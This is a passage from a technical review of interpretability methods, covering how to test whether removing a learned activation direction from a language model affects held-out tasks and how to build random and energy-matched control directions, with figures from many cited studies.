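Each of the five folds produces its own direction, which is tested on only one held-out task. The average excess drop therefore describes the fitting procedure rather than any one direction. It estimates the excess drop researchers would see if they fitted a direction to similar tasks in the same way and tested it on another task. A final direction fitted on all five tasks would have no held-out test.

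Researchers should report the cosines between the fold directions, because very different directions would make it hard to speak of one shared feature. High cosines are less informative than they look, however. Any two folds have three of their four fitting tasks in common. If the five tasks' differences of means are equally long and mutually perpendicular, the fold directions still have a cosine of 3/4, although the tasks share nothing. More generally, if every pair of tasks has cosine ρ, then

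cosine between two fold directions = (3 + 13ρ) / (4 + 12ρ)

cosine between a fold direction and the held-out task's own direction = 4ρ / √(4 + 12ρ)

The last column below applies the earlier formula √(1 − c²) to the second of these cosines.

| Cosine between single tasks (ρ) | Between fold directions | Fold direction and held-out task's own | Share of held-out difference left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
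| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Removal would leave 95 percent of the held-out task's difference in place, even though a cosine of 0.88 between folds would look like strong agreement. It is therefore better to also report the cosines between single-task directions and the cosine between each fold direction and the held-out task's own direction, which researchers can compute after the test.

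These cosines should be compared with those that noise alone produces. Kamiński and colleagues fitted directions on random halves of the same dataset and found that they differed by 14 to 29 degrees (cosines of 0.97 to 0.87). Directions from different tasks can hardly be expected to agree more closely. The comparison also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the raw activations of all six models, the direction for questions that nobody can answer was further from the other directions than those were from each other. After rescaling by the covariance of the activations, this was not clearly true in any of the models.

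A low cosine can have several causes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that directions for hallucination were nearly perpendicular across datasets. It argues that prompt templates and formatting were not the main cause, because directions within a single dataset largely agreed. That agreement is evidence against formatting as the cause only if the format varied within the dataset. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) raises the possibility that a model represents the same structure in different subspaces for different domains. Learning a rotation between the subspaces partly repaired a transfer that had failed. In such a model, removing one domain's direction might leave the other domain unaffected even though both use the same kind of computation.

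### A transfer matrix or a sealed task

Researchers could instead fit a direction on each task and test it on each of the others. With five tasks, this gives a transfer matrix of 20 results, which shows which tasks each direction affects. The effects need not be symmetric. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) identified components for country facts, word translation and verb forms, removed each set, and scored all three tasks. Removing the country components left accuracy mostly intact, while removing the verb components lowered it on every task. An average over leave-one-task-out folds would not have shown this difference. When testing a set on its own task, the study excluded items that overlapped with those used to find the set.

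The matrix is weaker in one respect, because each of its directions comes from a single task, with only 100 questions in the invented study and all of that task's peculiarities. Fitting on four tasks averages out some of these peculiarities. With ρ = 0.2, a single-task direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the held-out task's own direction, and the four-task average has a cosine of 0.32. The matrix is therefore better for finding which tasks are related, and leave-one-task-out is better for testing whether the tasks have something in common. Kamiński and colleagues ran both.

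Holding out a single task until the end is simpler than leave-one-task-out. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tuning on one set of workloads and reporting the final numbers on another. Researchers can explore the other tasks freely, fit one final direction, and test it once on the held-out task. Unlike a leave-one-task-out result, the result then applies to the direction they would publish. But 100 questions from a single task may mislead if that task is unusual.

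Leave-one-task-out tests every task, so researchers eventually see every task's score. If they then change the fitting method and rerun the test, all five tasks have influenced the method, even if each fold strictly excluded its held-out task. Kamiński and colleagues guarded against this by committing their decision rules to version control before each analysis. They acknowledge that this record shows only the order of events, since they kept it themselves and some runs began within minutes of the commit. With six or more tasks, it is probably best to set one task aside until the method is final and use leave-one-task-out on the rest.

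### Published examples

Few published language-model studies both leave out a whole task and test the effect of removing a direction. Those that leave out a task, dataset or topic usually measure how well a probe or another fitted function predicts the held-out data. Fomin left out datasets, Kamiński and colleagues left out kinds of unanswerable question, and *Multilingual Embedding Probes* left out collections of learners' texts. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) trained probes on several datasets and tested them on another. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) left out one concept at a time and fitted its main matrix and temperature setting without that concept. Kamiński and colleagues planned an intervention but did not run it, and they say their results therefore don't show that the model uses the directions.

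Removal studies have mostly tested new questions from the same task, as Jalal-Kamali and *LangFIR* did, or used a transfer matrix. One of the closest matches is a robotics paper, *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026). It trained a probe to recognize four basic movements in a robot model's activations, then removed the four-dimensional subspace the probe used. On held-out tasks, the success rate after removal was 0.30, compared with an average of 0.60 across ten random subspaces of the same size. On tasks the model had trained on, removing the learned subspace lowered success only from 0.84 to 0.79. However, the held-out tasks appear to be ones that the robot model had not trained on, and a leave-one-task-out test would also have to keep them out of the probe's training data.

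## What cross-task experiments have found

When removing a direction fitted on one task lowers accuracy on another, both tasks may need a skill that depends on the direction, they may only share a format, or the removal may have damaged the model's performance generally. Comparing the result with the removal of random directions only partly checks for general damage, because removing a learned direction can cause general damage that removing a random one doesn't.

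### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about tasks that share only the skill or only the format.

| Task tested | If the direction carries the skill | If it carries the format | If removal does general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same skill, new format | Accuracy falls | No change | Accuracy falls |
| New skill, same format | No change | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
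| New skill, new format | No change | No change | Accuracy falls |

In the invented study, task A has the same option letters as the fitting tasks, so any of the explanations could account for the excess drop of 6 points. If the drop is still 5 points when the options are labeled 1 to 4, the letters explain little of it. If removal also lowers the score by 5 points on a task with no options and no obvious use for confidence, such as copying a list of words, general damage becomes the most likely explanation.

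### A subspace for logical inference

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, come closest to testing every row of this table. They asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B whether short arguments were valid, where 1 meant valid and 2 meant invalid. One invalid argument was that if a desk is cool then it is pink, this desk is pink, and so it is cool.

To find the subspace, the researchers kept a rank-k subspace at one layer and set everything outside it to its average on neutral text. They adjusted the subspace until the model's next-token probabilities on the logic questions stayed close to those of the intact model. Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma. To test removal, they deleted this subspace and kept everything else.

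Averaged over the two models, accuracy fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 to about chance (0.50) on new items, on three families of wording left out of the fitting, and on arguments made of invented words. Accuracy hardly changed on word recall, one-digit multiplication, a test of naming ink colors, or MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Predictions on ordinary text barely changed either. Kean and Boix-Adsera did not remove random subspaces for comparison, but these results make general damage to the models unlikely. They fitted subspaces at 15 depths and highlight one layer per model, so the contrast between affected and unaffected tasks may be overstated if they chose those layers after seeing the results.

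The MMLU questions also had the labels 1 and 2, so the subspace in the middle layers can't just encode the label. At the last layer tested in Qwen, however, the subspace apparently did encode just the label. Removing it lowered MMLU accuracy to 0 percent with the labels 1 and 2 but didn't affect accuracy with A and B. Before removal, the two versions had scored within 0.6 points of each other. Guessing between two options would score about 50 percent, so the model had probably stopped giving valid labels, which counted as errors. In Gemma, removal at the last layer lowered accuracy on both versions, but by different amounts. The same procedure, fitted on the same task, can therefore find something close to a skill in the middle layers and an answer format in the last layers.

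It is less clear that the middle-layer subspace carries the skill of logical inference. In Qwen, activations within it separate valid arguments from invalid ones, so it may encode the verdict rather than the reasoning that produces it. Exam questions don't require such a verdict, so it would not be surprising if removing the subspace left performance on them intact. PrOntoQA is a more informative test because it asks for deductions over invented categories, such as whether Hannah is a snick if she is a blint and all blints are snicks. Removal did affect performance on this task. But PrOntoQA also requires a judgment about what follows from the premises, and some of its false statements make the same mistake as the invalid arguments. The effect could therefore mean that the tasks share either an inference skill or a representation of the verdict.

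Kean and Boix-Adsera also show that unchanged accuracy on a task can easily mislead. In an early version of PrOntoQA, answering "true" whenever the queried word appeared in the premises was right 800 times out of 800. Qwen scored 0.998 on that version and 0.736 after they fixed it. If they had kept the early version, unchanged accuracy after removal would not have been evidence about deduction. On a test of abstract patterns, Qwen scored only 0.540 before removal, so there was almost no room for its accuracy to fall.

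Averages can also hide an effect. Three of the 59 sources in their MMLU set are about logic. If all three fell from the average score of about 0.83 to chance, the overall average would drop by less than 2 points.

### Two languages with no shared vocabulary

Riemenschneider and Frank went further in changing the format while keeping the skill the same. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, each in two artificial languages that shared no number tokens. For each language, they averaged the activations for each answer and took the subspace spanned by the eight directions along which these averages varied most. They then removed one language's subspace while the model worked in the other.

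The table shows the loss in addition accuracy, in percentage points, after removal from the final residual stream. Each column is an average over 20 models, and the models in the last two columns had also learned a second operation.

| Subspace removed | Addition only | Addition and subtraction | Addition and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 99.2 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Other language, same model | 98.9 | 93.5 | 97.9 |
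| Same language, another model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 22.9 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.7 | 23.4 |

Removing the other language's subspace did almost as much damage as removing the model's own subspace for that language, and the two languages shared no tokens that could explain this. In models that had learned only addition, the random control also rules out general damage. In models that had learned to pick the larger of two numbers, the excess drop is smaller but still about 75 points.

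The third row tests whether any subspace learned from the same task would have the same effect, using one from a separately trained model. That subspace did about as much damage as a random one. The two models' subspaces overlapped only about as much as random subspaces do (0.216 against 0.211, where 1 means identical), because nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates. The subspace from another model is therefore little more than a second random control.

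The result also shows a limit of using cosines to judge whether two tasks share a feature. In the addition-only models, the averages for the same answer in the two languages had a mean cosine of 0.015, yet the languages' subspaces overlapped by 0.944. The two languages used the same eight dimensions but arranged the numbers differently within them, so comparing single directions would have missed the overlap. For the same reason, the effect of removal depends on how many directions are removed. Removing the other language's top two directions lowered the score by 56 points, removing the top four lowered it by 87, and removing all eight lowered it by 99.

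These experiments are closer to rewording a task than to testing a new one, because both languages express the same operation and the subspace holds the answer just before the model outputs it. They show that a model can use the same subspace for one skill in two formats, but they don't show that it can do so for different skills.

### Role vectors and general damage

Removal looked much less selective in *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?* (2025). Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio fitted directions for 29 roles, such as mathematician, dentist and politician. For each role, they averaged activations over 128 prompts that someone in that role might write and subtracted the average over 128 generic instructions. They then removed the direction at every layer and tested the model on eight categories of four-option MMLU questions. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 9B, as percentage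 changes from the score before removal.

| Role vector removed | Math | Electrical engineering and computing | Law | Medicine | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | −25.0 | −21.0 | −20.1 | −16.0 | −9.7 |
| Dentist | −16.7 | −17.9 | −15.1 | −9.5 | −6.5 |
| Physician | −5.9 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Politician | +46.4 | +3.1 | +5.0 | +3.6 | −1.6 |

If the vectors carried knowledge of a field, removing one should harm performance most in its own category. This happened for only 8 of the 29 vectors. For 17 of the 29, the largest drop was in electrical engineering and computing, although only five of the roles belong to that category. Removing the dentist vector harmed performance in law and math more than in medicine.

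Even the mathematician vector fits the expected pattern only when drops are measured relative to accuracy before removal. Math accuracy fell by 25 percent of its initial value, from 29 percent to about 22, a loss of about 7 points. Engineering and computing accuracy fell from 66 percent to about 52, a loss of about 14 points. Math accuracy had little room to fall because it started only 4 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

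Every category used the same question format, so general damage and the shared format would each lead to losses in every category. The comparison also didn't include random directions. Neither explanation accounts for why removing the politician vector raised math accuracy from 29 percent to about 42 percent. Adding the vector also raised math accuracy, by 4.7 percent in relative terms, so adding and removing it did not have opposite effects.

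Removing a vector lowered accuracy in its own category in all 29 cases, partly because of how the vectors were selected. For each role, Potertì and colleagues had many candidate vectors from different layers and token positions. They kept only those that improved validation accuracy in the role's category when added and did not improve it when removed.

The published figures may include those validation questions. The test set had 60 law questions and the baseline was 69 percent, so one question should change the score by about 2.4 percent in relative terms. But the results contain changes of 0.7 percent, which is the effect of one question when all 200 law questions are counted. The other categories show the same mismatch. The scores outside a role's own category are more trustworthy because they were not used to choose its vector. They are also the strongest evidence of general damage.

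### Removing neurons across 46 tasks

Interventions on individual neurons have produced a much sharper boundary between tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. For each task, they used gradients to estimate how much each feed-forward neuron contributed, and selected the top 0.1 percent. They then replaced these neurons' activations while the model did each of the other 45 tasks, which gives 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. The replacement values came from another version of the same problem with a different answer, but setting the activations to zero or to their means gave similar results.

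| Domain the neurons came from | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Formal reasoning dominates the overall within-domain average because it contains 20 of the 46 tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting the domains equally lowers the average drop from 25.9 to 19.1, still several times the cross-domain drop.

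The small losses in other domains are good evidence against general damage. Skill is harder to separate from format because tasks in the same domain often resemble each other. Formal reasoning, for example, includes nine arithmetic tasks, several of which differ mainly in whether they use digits or words. Two checks suggest that format isn't the full explanation. GPT-2 can represent the tasks' vocabulary but can't do the reasoning, and its important neurons showed only a division between language and everything else. Han and colleagues also found that similar prompts did not fully explain which tasks shared neurons. Both checks concern the overlap between sets of neurons, so they don't show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from format.

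The study is only loosely comparable to experiments that remove directions, because a neuron is a fixed unit of the model, while a learned direction can combine contributions from many neurons. The study supports the idea that tasks in the same domain share mechanisms, but a direction fitted on one task may not capture them.

### Exchanging values along a direction

A direction can affect one task and transfer poorly to another even when the prompts have the same structure. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims that contradicted what they had learned in training. A prompt might present the claim that grass is purple as definite or as an unverified rumor. The model was more likely to repeat a claim when the prompt presented it as more authoritative.

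They fitted a direction for authority on prompts where the claim was true, using the difference of means. On the false claims, they then patched this direction both ways, exchanging the components of each pair of high- and low-authority prompts. Unlike removal, this gives each prompt a value that the model actually produced for the other. They did this at eight layers and measured

gap closure = [(p_L′ − p_L) + (p_H − p_H′)] / (p_H − p_L)

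Here p_H and p_L are the rates at which the model repeats the false claim under high and low authority, and primes mark the same rates after the exchange. The formula adds the effects of both exchanges, so swapping the two rates completely would score 2 rather than 1.

One task asked about the colors of things and the other about what objects are made of. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task tested | Direction from the same task | Direction from the other task | Strongest matched control for the other task's direction |
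|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 0.736 | 0.214 | about 0.015 |
| Materials | 0.574 | 0.085 | 0.043 |

On the materials task, the original gap was 56 points. The task's own direction moved the two rates by a combined 32 points, and the color direction moved them by about 5. The two tasks had the same prompt format but different answers, so a shared format was not enough to make a direction transfer well. The materials direction did have some effect on the color task, where it clearly beat its controls. The comparison somewhat favors the color direction on its own task, because Shih and colleagues tested it on the same 36 subjects they had used to fit it, while they tested the materials direction on new objects.

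They also separated the direction from the values exchanged along it. When they kept the materials direction but inserted rescaled values from color prompts, gap closure was 0.684. It fell to 0.077 when they broke the link between the values and authority. Inserting a single average value for high or low authority worked about as well as inserting the rescaled color values. The transfer probably carried only whether authority was high or low, so it doesn't show that the two tasks encode authority in similar detail.

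Adding more directions increased the effect on the model's choices about unseen subjects, but no evidence linked that effect to authority. On color questions about new subjects, going from one direction to four raised the average effect of the two exchanges from 33 to 84 percent of the gap. Subspaces fitted with shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 draws at rank 2 and in 66 of 99 at rank 4.

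### When probes transfer and interventions do not

A probe can be accurate on a new task even when intervening along its direction at a single layer has little effect there. Shih and colleagues found this with questions about countries and US states. The authority direction from one set separated high- and low-authority prompts in the other with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Stated authority changed the model's choices by 45 to 49 points, but exchanging values along the imported direction changed them by at most 4 points at any of the 28 layers. However, they exchanged values at only one layer at a time, and on the color task a single exchange had a smaller effect than repeated ones, so intervening at several layers might have worked.

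Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found a similar mismatch in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took activations from the models' step-by-step reasoning and inserted each into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. Probes trained on one of 25 tasks to predict which insertions would lead to the correct answer did better than chance on another task in 587 of 600 task pairs, for both models. The average AUROC was modest, at 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, and was higher when both tasks needed the same type of reasoning.

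They then built a direction for each question from its own successful and unsuccessful activations. Rotating the model's last activation to point along this direction raised accuracy from 46 to 85 percent in Llama and from 52 to 86 percent in Qwen. When they averaged the directions over a task, the benefit disappeared. Accuracy was 46 percent in Llama and 50 percent in Qwen, even on the questions used to build the directions.

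The average direction may have failed because averaging over a task mixes together the answers to its questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to decide which activations were successful, so a question's direction may partly encode its answer. This can't fully explain the failure, since on arithmetic problems the models often wrote out short calculations before answering. The rotation also replaces the activation's entire original direction, which could hide a smaller component that the questions share. The failure is therefore weak evidence that removing a shared component would have no effect.

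Removing a subspace can also impair performance in a language to which a classifier does not transfer. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier in one language to recognize sums equal to zero. In the addition-only models, it scored 50.2 percent in the other language, where guessing would score 50. But removing one language's subspace from the same models eliminated almost all addition accuracy in the other language.

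## Random directions as a baseline

The simplest control is an isotropic random direction, which is equally likely to point anywhere in activation space. To generate one, researchers draw d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, where d is the width of the residual stream, and divide the resulting vector by its length. They then remove it the same way they removed the learned direction. Both removals delete one dimension, but the random one usually deletes far less of the activation, so removing the learned direction can easily do more damage.

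### The geometry of a random direction

Let r be a random unit vector in d dimensions and u any fixed unit vector. The squares of r's coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Rotating the axes until u lies along the first one doesn't change the distribution of r. The cosine r·u therefore has the same distribution as a single coordinate, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

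At a width of 4,096, the cosine between a random direction r and any given direction u has a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016. Removing r deletes on average 1/4,096 (0.024 percent) of an activation's squared length, so an activation of length 100 typically moves by about 1.6. About 95 percent of draws have a cosine with u between −0.031 and 0.031, and a draw at the edge of that range removes about 0.1 percent of the squared length of a vector along u. If the model distinguishes two answers by a difference along u, removing a typical r leaves 99.99 percent of the length of that difference.

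Removing a random direction therefore tests whether the intervention is harmful in itself, either because the code corrupts the activations in some unintended way or because the task is so fragile that almost any small change affects it. Both possibilities are worth ruling out, but this control doesn't show what would happen if researchers removed another direction as prominent as the learned one.

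### How much variance a learned direction carries

The variance of the activations along a unit direction v is vᵀΣv, where Σ is now the covariance of all the activations. Some papers call this the direction's energy. For a random direction, it averages 1/d of the total variance. Learned directions usually have much more, because researchers fit them to a difference that is visible in the data.

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) measured the mismatch for 636 short sentences, each scored from −5 (despair) to 5 (compassion and peace). Zhao used regression to fit a direction for the score in four sentence-embedding models and in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B. The last two columns below follow from the models' widths.

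| Model | Width | Learned direction's share of variance | Average share for a random direction (1/d) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 384 | 1.63% | 0.26% | 6 |
| MPNet | 768 | 2.07% | 0.13% | 16 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1,024 | 2.94% | 0.10% | 30 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 3.59% | 0.10% | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 2,048 | 4.82% | 0.05% | 99 |

Zhao's measured averages for random directions ranged from 0.049 to 0.259 percent, almost exactly what the formula gives for the widest and narrowest models. In every model, the learned direction had a larger share than any of the 500 random ones. However, the ratio is a poor way to compare models, because it varies by a factor of 16 in this table while the learned share varies by a factor of 3, and most of the difference comes from the width.

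After the learned direction was removed from Qwen2.5-3B's activations, a new regression could explain 27 percent of the scores' variance, down from 78 percent. Zhao reports the random directions' shares of the activation variance but gives no regression results after removing them. Removing one could hardly have changed the regression result, since it deletes only about 0.05 percent of the activation variance.

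Activations can also vary too little along a learned direction for it to be worth removing. Researchers often standardize activations before training a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Converting the probe's direction back to the original coordinates divides each weight by the same standard deviation, which favors coordinates that barely vary. Suppose two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe weights them equally. In the original coordinates, the direction is (0.1, 10) before scaling to unit length, almost entirely along the second axis. The variance along it is 0.02, compared with an average of 50 for a random direction.

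Jiang found a less extreme case in the pretrained Mamba on Parity, where the variance along the probe's direction averaged 1.0 times that along a random one and never exceeded 2.4 times. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02 percent. This is very little evidence about whether the model uses the direction, because removing it changed the activations so little. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below 3. The threshold is arbitrary, but the ratio is easy to compute and worth reporting beside any drop near zero.

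### What the control can match

| What the control matches | Explanation it rules out | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and token positions | Intervening there is harmful in itself | The learned removal deletes more |
| Rank | Deleting that many dimensions is harmful | The learned dimensions carry more variance |
| Length, when adding a vector | Any push of that length is harmful | The model is more sensitive along directions that its activations normally occupy |
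| Energy | Deleting that much variance is harmful | The learned direction also carries something that many tasks need |

When researchers remove one direction at every layer, the closest control removes the same random direction at every layer. Drawing a new random direction for each layer would delete up to 80 different dimensions in an 80-layer model, although later layers could restore some of what the earlier removals deleted.

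Rank matters more as the number of directions grows, because a random subspace of rank k in a model of width d contains on average k/d of an activation's squared length. That is 0.2 percent for 8 directions at a width of 4,096, but a third for 256 directions at a width of 768. The damage also depends on the task and the model, so a rank at which random removal is harmless on one task may not be harmless on another. Removing up to 100 random directions out of 128 barely affected Jiang's small models on Parity, but on Dyck-2, removing 32 lowered accuracy above chance by 28 percent for the LSTM and 14 percent for the GRU. This may be because Parity has only two answers, which can remain distinguishable after the difference between them shrinks, while Dyck-2 has eleven.

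Removing a direction r moves the activation h by |h·r|, which depends on both h and r. Every direction used for removal has length one, so a random direction of "equal norm" is no better matched than any other random direction. Matching length is useful when researchers add a vector, because h + αr always moves the activation by α.

Researchers could match the size of the change instead by subtracting the learned component along the random direction:

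h' = h − (h·v)r

Each activation then moves exactly as far as removing v would move it. This rules out the explanation that any displacement of that size would do the same damage. However, the component along v stays almost intact, so this control adds a vector whose strength varies between tokens and doesn't test the effect of deleting information.

Energy is natural to match when testing removal, but the right measure of it depends on the removal formula. Mean-preserving removal changes an activation by (h − m)·v along v, so its average squared change is the variance along v. Zero removal also deletes the average component, which adds (m·v)². In the earlier example with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), two prompts had components of 7 and 2, so the average squared change is 6.25 for mean-preserving removal and (49 + 4)/2 = 26.5 for zero removal. A control direction with the same variance but an average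 component of zero would give an average squared change of only 6.25 under either formula. Controls for zero removal are therefore better matched on the average of (h·v)² than on the variance.

### Directions that follow the covariance

Some random directions resemble the natural variation in activations more closely than others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared several kinds by adding them to the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layer 6. Using about two million tokens of web text, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without each addition. The added vectors ranged in length from 0 to 101. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations was about 82.

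Besides isotropic directions, they tested two kinds that they call mixtures. A real mixture is the difference between two recorded activations. A covariance mixture is the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The mean cancels in both. If activations are sums of features along fixed directions, the difference between two real ones is also a combination of those features, while an isotropic direction mostly points where the activations hardly vary.

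At equal length, covariance mixtures changed the output more than isotropic directions did. Real mixtures had nearly the same effect as covariance mixtures, so most of the extra sensitivity seems to come from the covariance rather than from other properties of real activations.

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rebuild an activation from a few learned directions. In earlier work, replacing a GPT-2 activation with its rebuilt version changed the model's output much more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic direction. This looked like a defect specific to the autoencoders' errors. With covariance mixtures as the baseline, the gap generally shrank, and it nearly disappeared at layer 6, though results varied considerably between layers. All of the autoencoders' feature directions had more effect than isotropic directions, but only some had more effect than covariance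 mixtures. Isotropic controls alone would therefore have made all of the feature directions look unusually important to the model.

Lee and Heimersheim also explain why earlier covariance-based controls exaggerated the effect of random directions. Those controls pointed from the activation under test toward a random one, so they subtracted part of the original activation. They changed the output more than the mixtures did. This suggests that subtracting part of the original activation has a particularly large effect, and that adding a random direction is therefore a poor control for removing one.

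### Drawing energy-matched directions

A covariance-following direction need not have the same energy as the learned one. Suppose the activations vary equally along 100 perpendicular directions in a stream of width 4,096, and not at all along the rest. A covariance mixture always lies among those 100 directions, so it carries 1 percent of the total variance, or 41 times the isotropic average. That would match a learned direction with a 1 percent share but fall well short of one with 3 percent. (No direction could have 3 percent in this simplified case, but real activations vary unequally, so some directions have much more than the average mixture.)

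Jiang draws 10,000 random unit vectors and keeps as matches the 200 along which the variance is closest to the variance along the probe's direction. The target is a difference of at most 20 percent, but Jiang allows a larger one if fewer than 200 vectors qualify.

Drawing isotropic random directions and keeping those that match the learned direction's energy works only when that energy is near the isotropic average. For a learned direction with 30 times the average energy, fewer than one draw in a million would come within 20 percent, even if all the variance lay along a single axis, which makes high-energy draws as common as possible. Finding 200 matches among 10,000 draws becomes unlikely once the learned direction has more than about 6 times the average energy. Jiang reports that most of the probe directions had tens of times the energy of a random one. Unless the candidates came from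 another distribution, the controls in those cases must have had much less energy than the learned directions.

Mixing an isotropic direction with a covariance-following one avoids this problem:

1. Record activations from the fitting tasks at the layer and token positions of the removal, and compute the energy of v.
2. Draw an isotropic direction a.
3. Subtract one randomly chosen activation from another to get b.
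4. Subtract from a and b their components along v, and scale each to length one.
5. Compute the energies of a and b. If the energy of v does not lie between them, draw again.
6. Let r be (1 − t)a + tb, scaled to length one, and adjust t between 0 and 1 until r has the same energy as v.
7. Repeat from step 2 for each further control.

Suppose the isotropic average energy is 1, and v, a and b have energies of 41, 1 and 60. If a and b are nearly perpendicular and vary independently, r matches v's energy when its squared weights are (41 − 1)/(60 − 1) = 0.68 on b and 0.32 on a.

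Step 4 matters because directions that follow the covariance tend to overlap with v. If v accounts for 3 percent of the variance, its cosine with a covariance mixture is typically √0.03, or 0.17, about eleven times the isotropic figure at this width. Without this step, the controls would delete part of the learned direction, which would understate the excess drop. If v is the direction of greatest variance, though, usually no perpendicular direction can match its energy, so the researchers have to use controls with less energy and report the difference.

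The match also holds only for the data and layer used to compute it. A study that fits v at layer 40 and removes it at every layer should report the energies of v and its controls at the other layers, because they may differ there. It should also report these energies on the held-out task, since computing them requires the task's questions but not its answers.

In the invented study, removing isotropic directions lowered accuracy on task A from 62 to 61 on average, leaving an excess drop of 61 − 55 = 6 points. If removing energy-matched directions lowered it to 58, the excess would be 58 − 55 = 3 points. Half of the 6-point excess would then be what we should expect from removing any direction with that much variance. Even an exact energy match doesn't guarantee equal general damage, so some studies match the off-target KL instead.

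### Controls that had little effect

Removing Jiang's selected controls barely affected the models, lowering accuracy above chance by an average of at most 0.004 of its value in each of the 32 combinations tested. In four combinations reported in more detail, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy above chance by 19 to 69 percent, while the controls averaged 0.003 percent or less, and the probe's direction did more damage than any of its 200 controls. The appendix and the main text disagree on some of the drops for the probe's direction. The result shows that typical random directions don't matter in these models. Jiang also concludes that the amount of variance deleted cannot explain the damage, but that conclusion requires a closer energy match than isotropic draws are likely to provide.

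Jalal-Kamali's random control also had little effect on how often the model asked a clarifying question. The random removal changed the classification of only four of the 100 responses. The excess drops in the rate of clarifying questions were 20 and 36 percentage points in the two halves of the data.

The random intervention did, however, change the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first half and 44 in the second. Jalal-Kamali takes this as evidence that the intervention was active but left the behavior intact. The changes do rule out a coding error that left the control with no effect. But the model's output was always the most probable next token, so a tiny change could switch one token for another that was almost as probable and alter all the text that followed. At this model's width of 8,192, a random direction accounts for about 0.012 percent of an activation's squared length.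 The changed wording therefore does not show that the control was comparable in strength to the learned removal.

A large ratio between learned and random effects can follow almost entirely from geometry. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) fitted difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. Henry measured the separation between activations for sentences that expressed a concept and those that did not, as the distance between the two means relative to the spread within each set. Removing the learned direction reduced this separation by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for random directions. The learned direction had a larger effect than any of the ten random directions in each of 472 pairings of a concept and a model.

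The ratio of the two averages is about 950, but removing a learned direction that points along the difference between the means is bound to reduce the distance between those means. A random direction has a typical cosine of 1/√d with that difference, so its effect shrinks as models get wider even if the learned direction's effect stays the same. Henry recognizes this and does not treat the ratio as an effect size. The outcome is also measured on the activations, so outperforming a random direction shows that the learned direction captures the concept's separation, but not that the model needs that direction for a task.

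### Controls that had large effects

Removing a random direction can substantially change a fragile behavior, as it did in some of Riemenschneider and Frank's arithmetic models. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found something similar when they asked models whether they had meant to give a response that someone else had begun. Averaged over ten random directions, removal narrowed the gap between how often models said they meant these responses and how often they said they meant their own. This happened in all four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-14B the gap narrowed about as much as when a learned direction was removed.

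Accuracy on MMLU stayed within 2.1 percent of its original value after either kind of removal. Removing a random direction may therefore affect the behavior under study even when it barely changes accuracy on a general benchmark, so researchers have to measure its effect on the same outcome they use for the learned direction.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) is the clearest example of a random control overturning an apparent success. The researchers disabled attention heads until a model's answer, such as a retelling of Cinderella, resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury or disease. They assessed the resemblance with a classifier trained on patients' transcripts. They then removed a learned aphasia direction after every layer to see whether this would undo the impairment.

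Removing the learned direction stopped answers from resembling aphasic speech in 53 of 54 cases, as scored by the classifier. Removing each of three random directions did so in 50 or 51. Answers counted as successes even if they became less coherent, and 52 of the 53 successes with the learned direction were scrambled text. Adding vectors to the activations gave a similar result, with success rates of 95 percent for the learned direction and 91 percent for random vectors of equal length.

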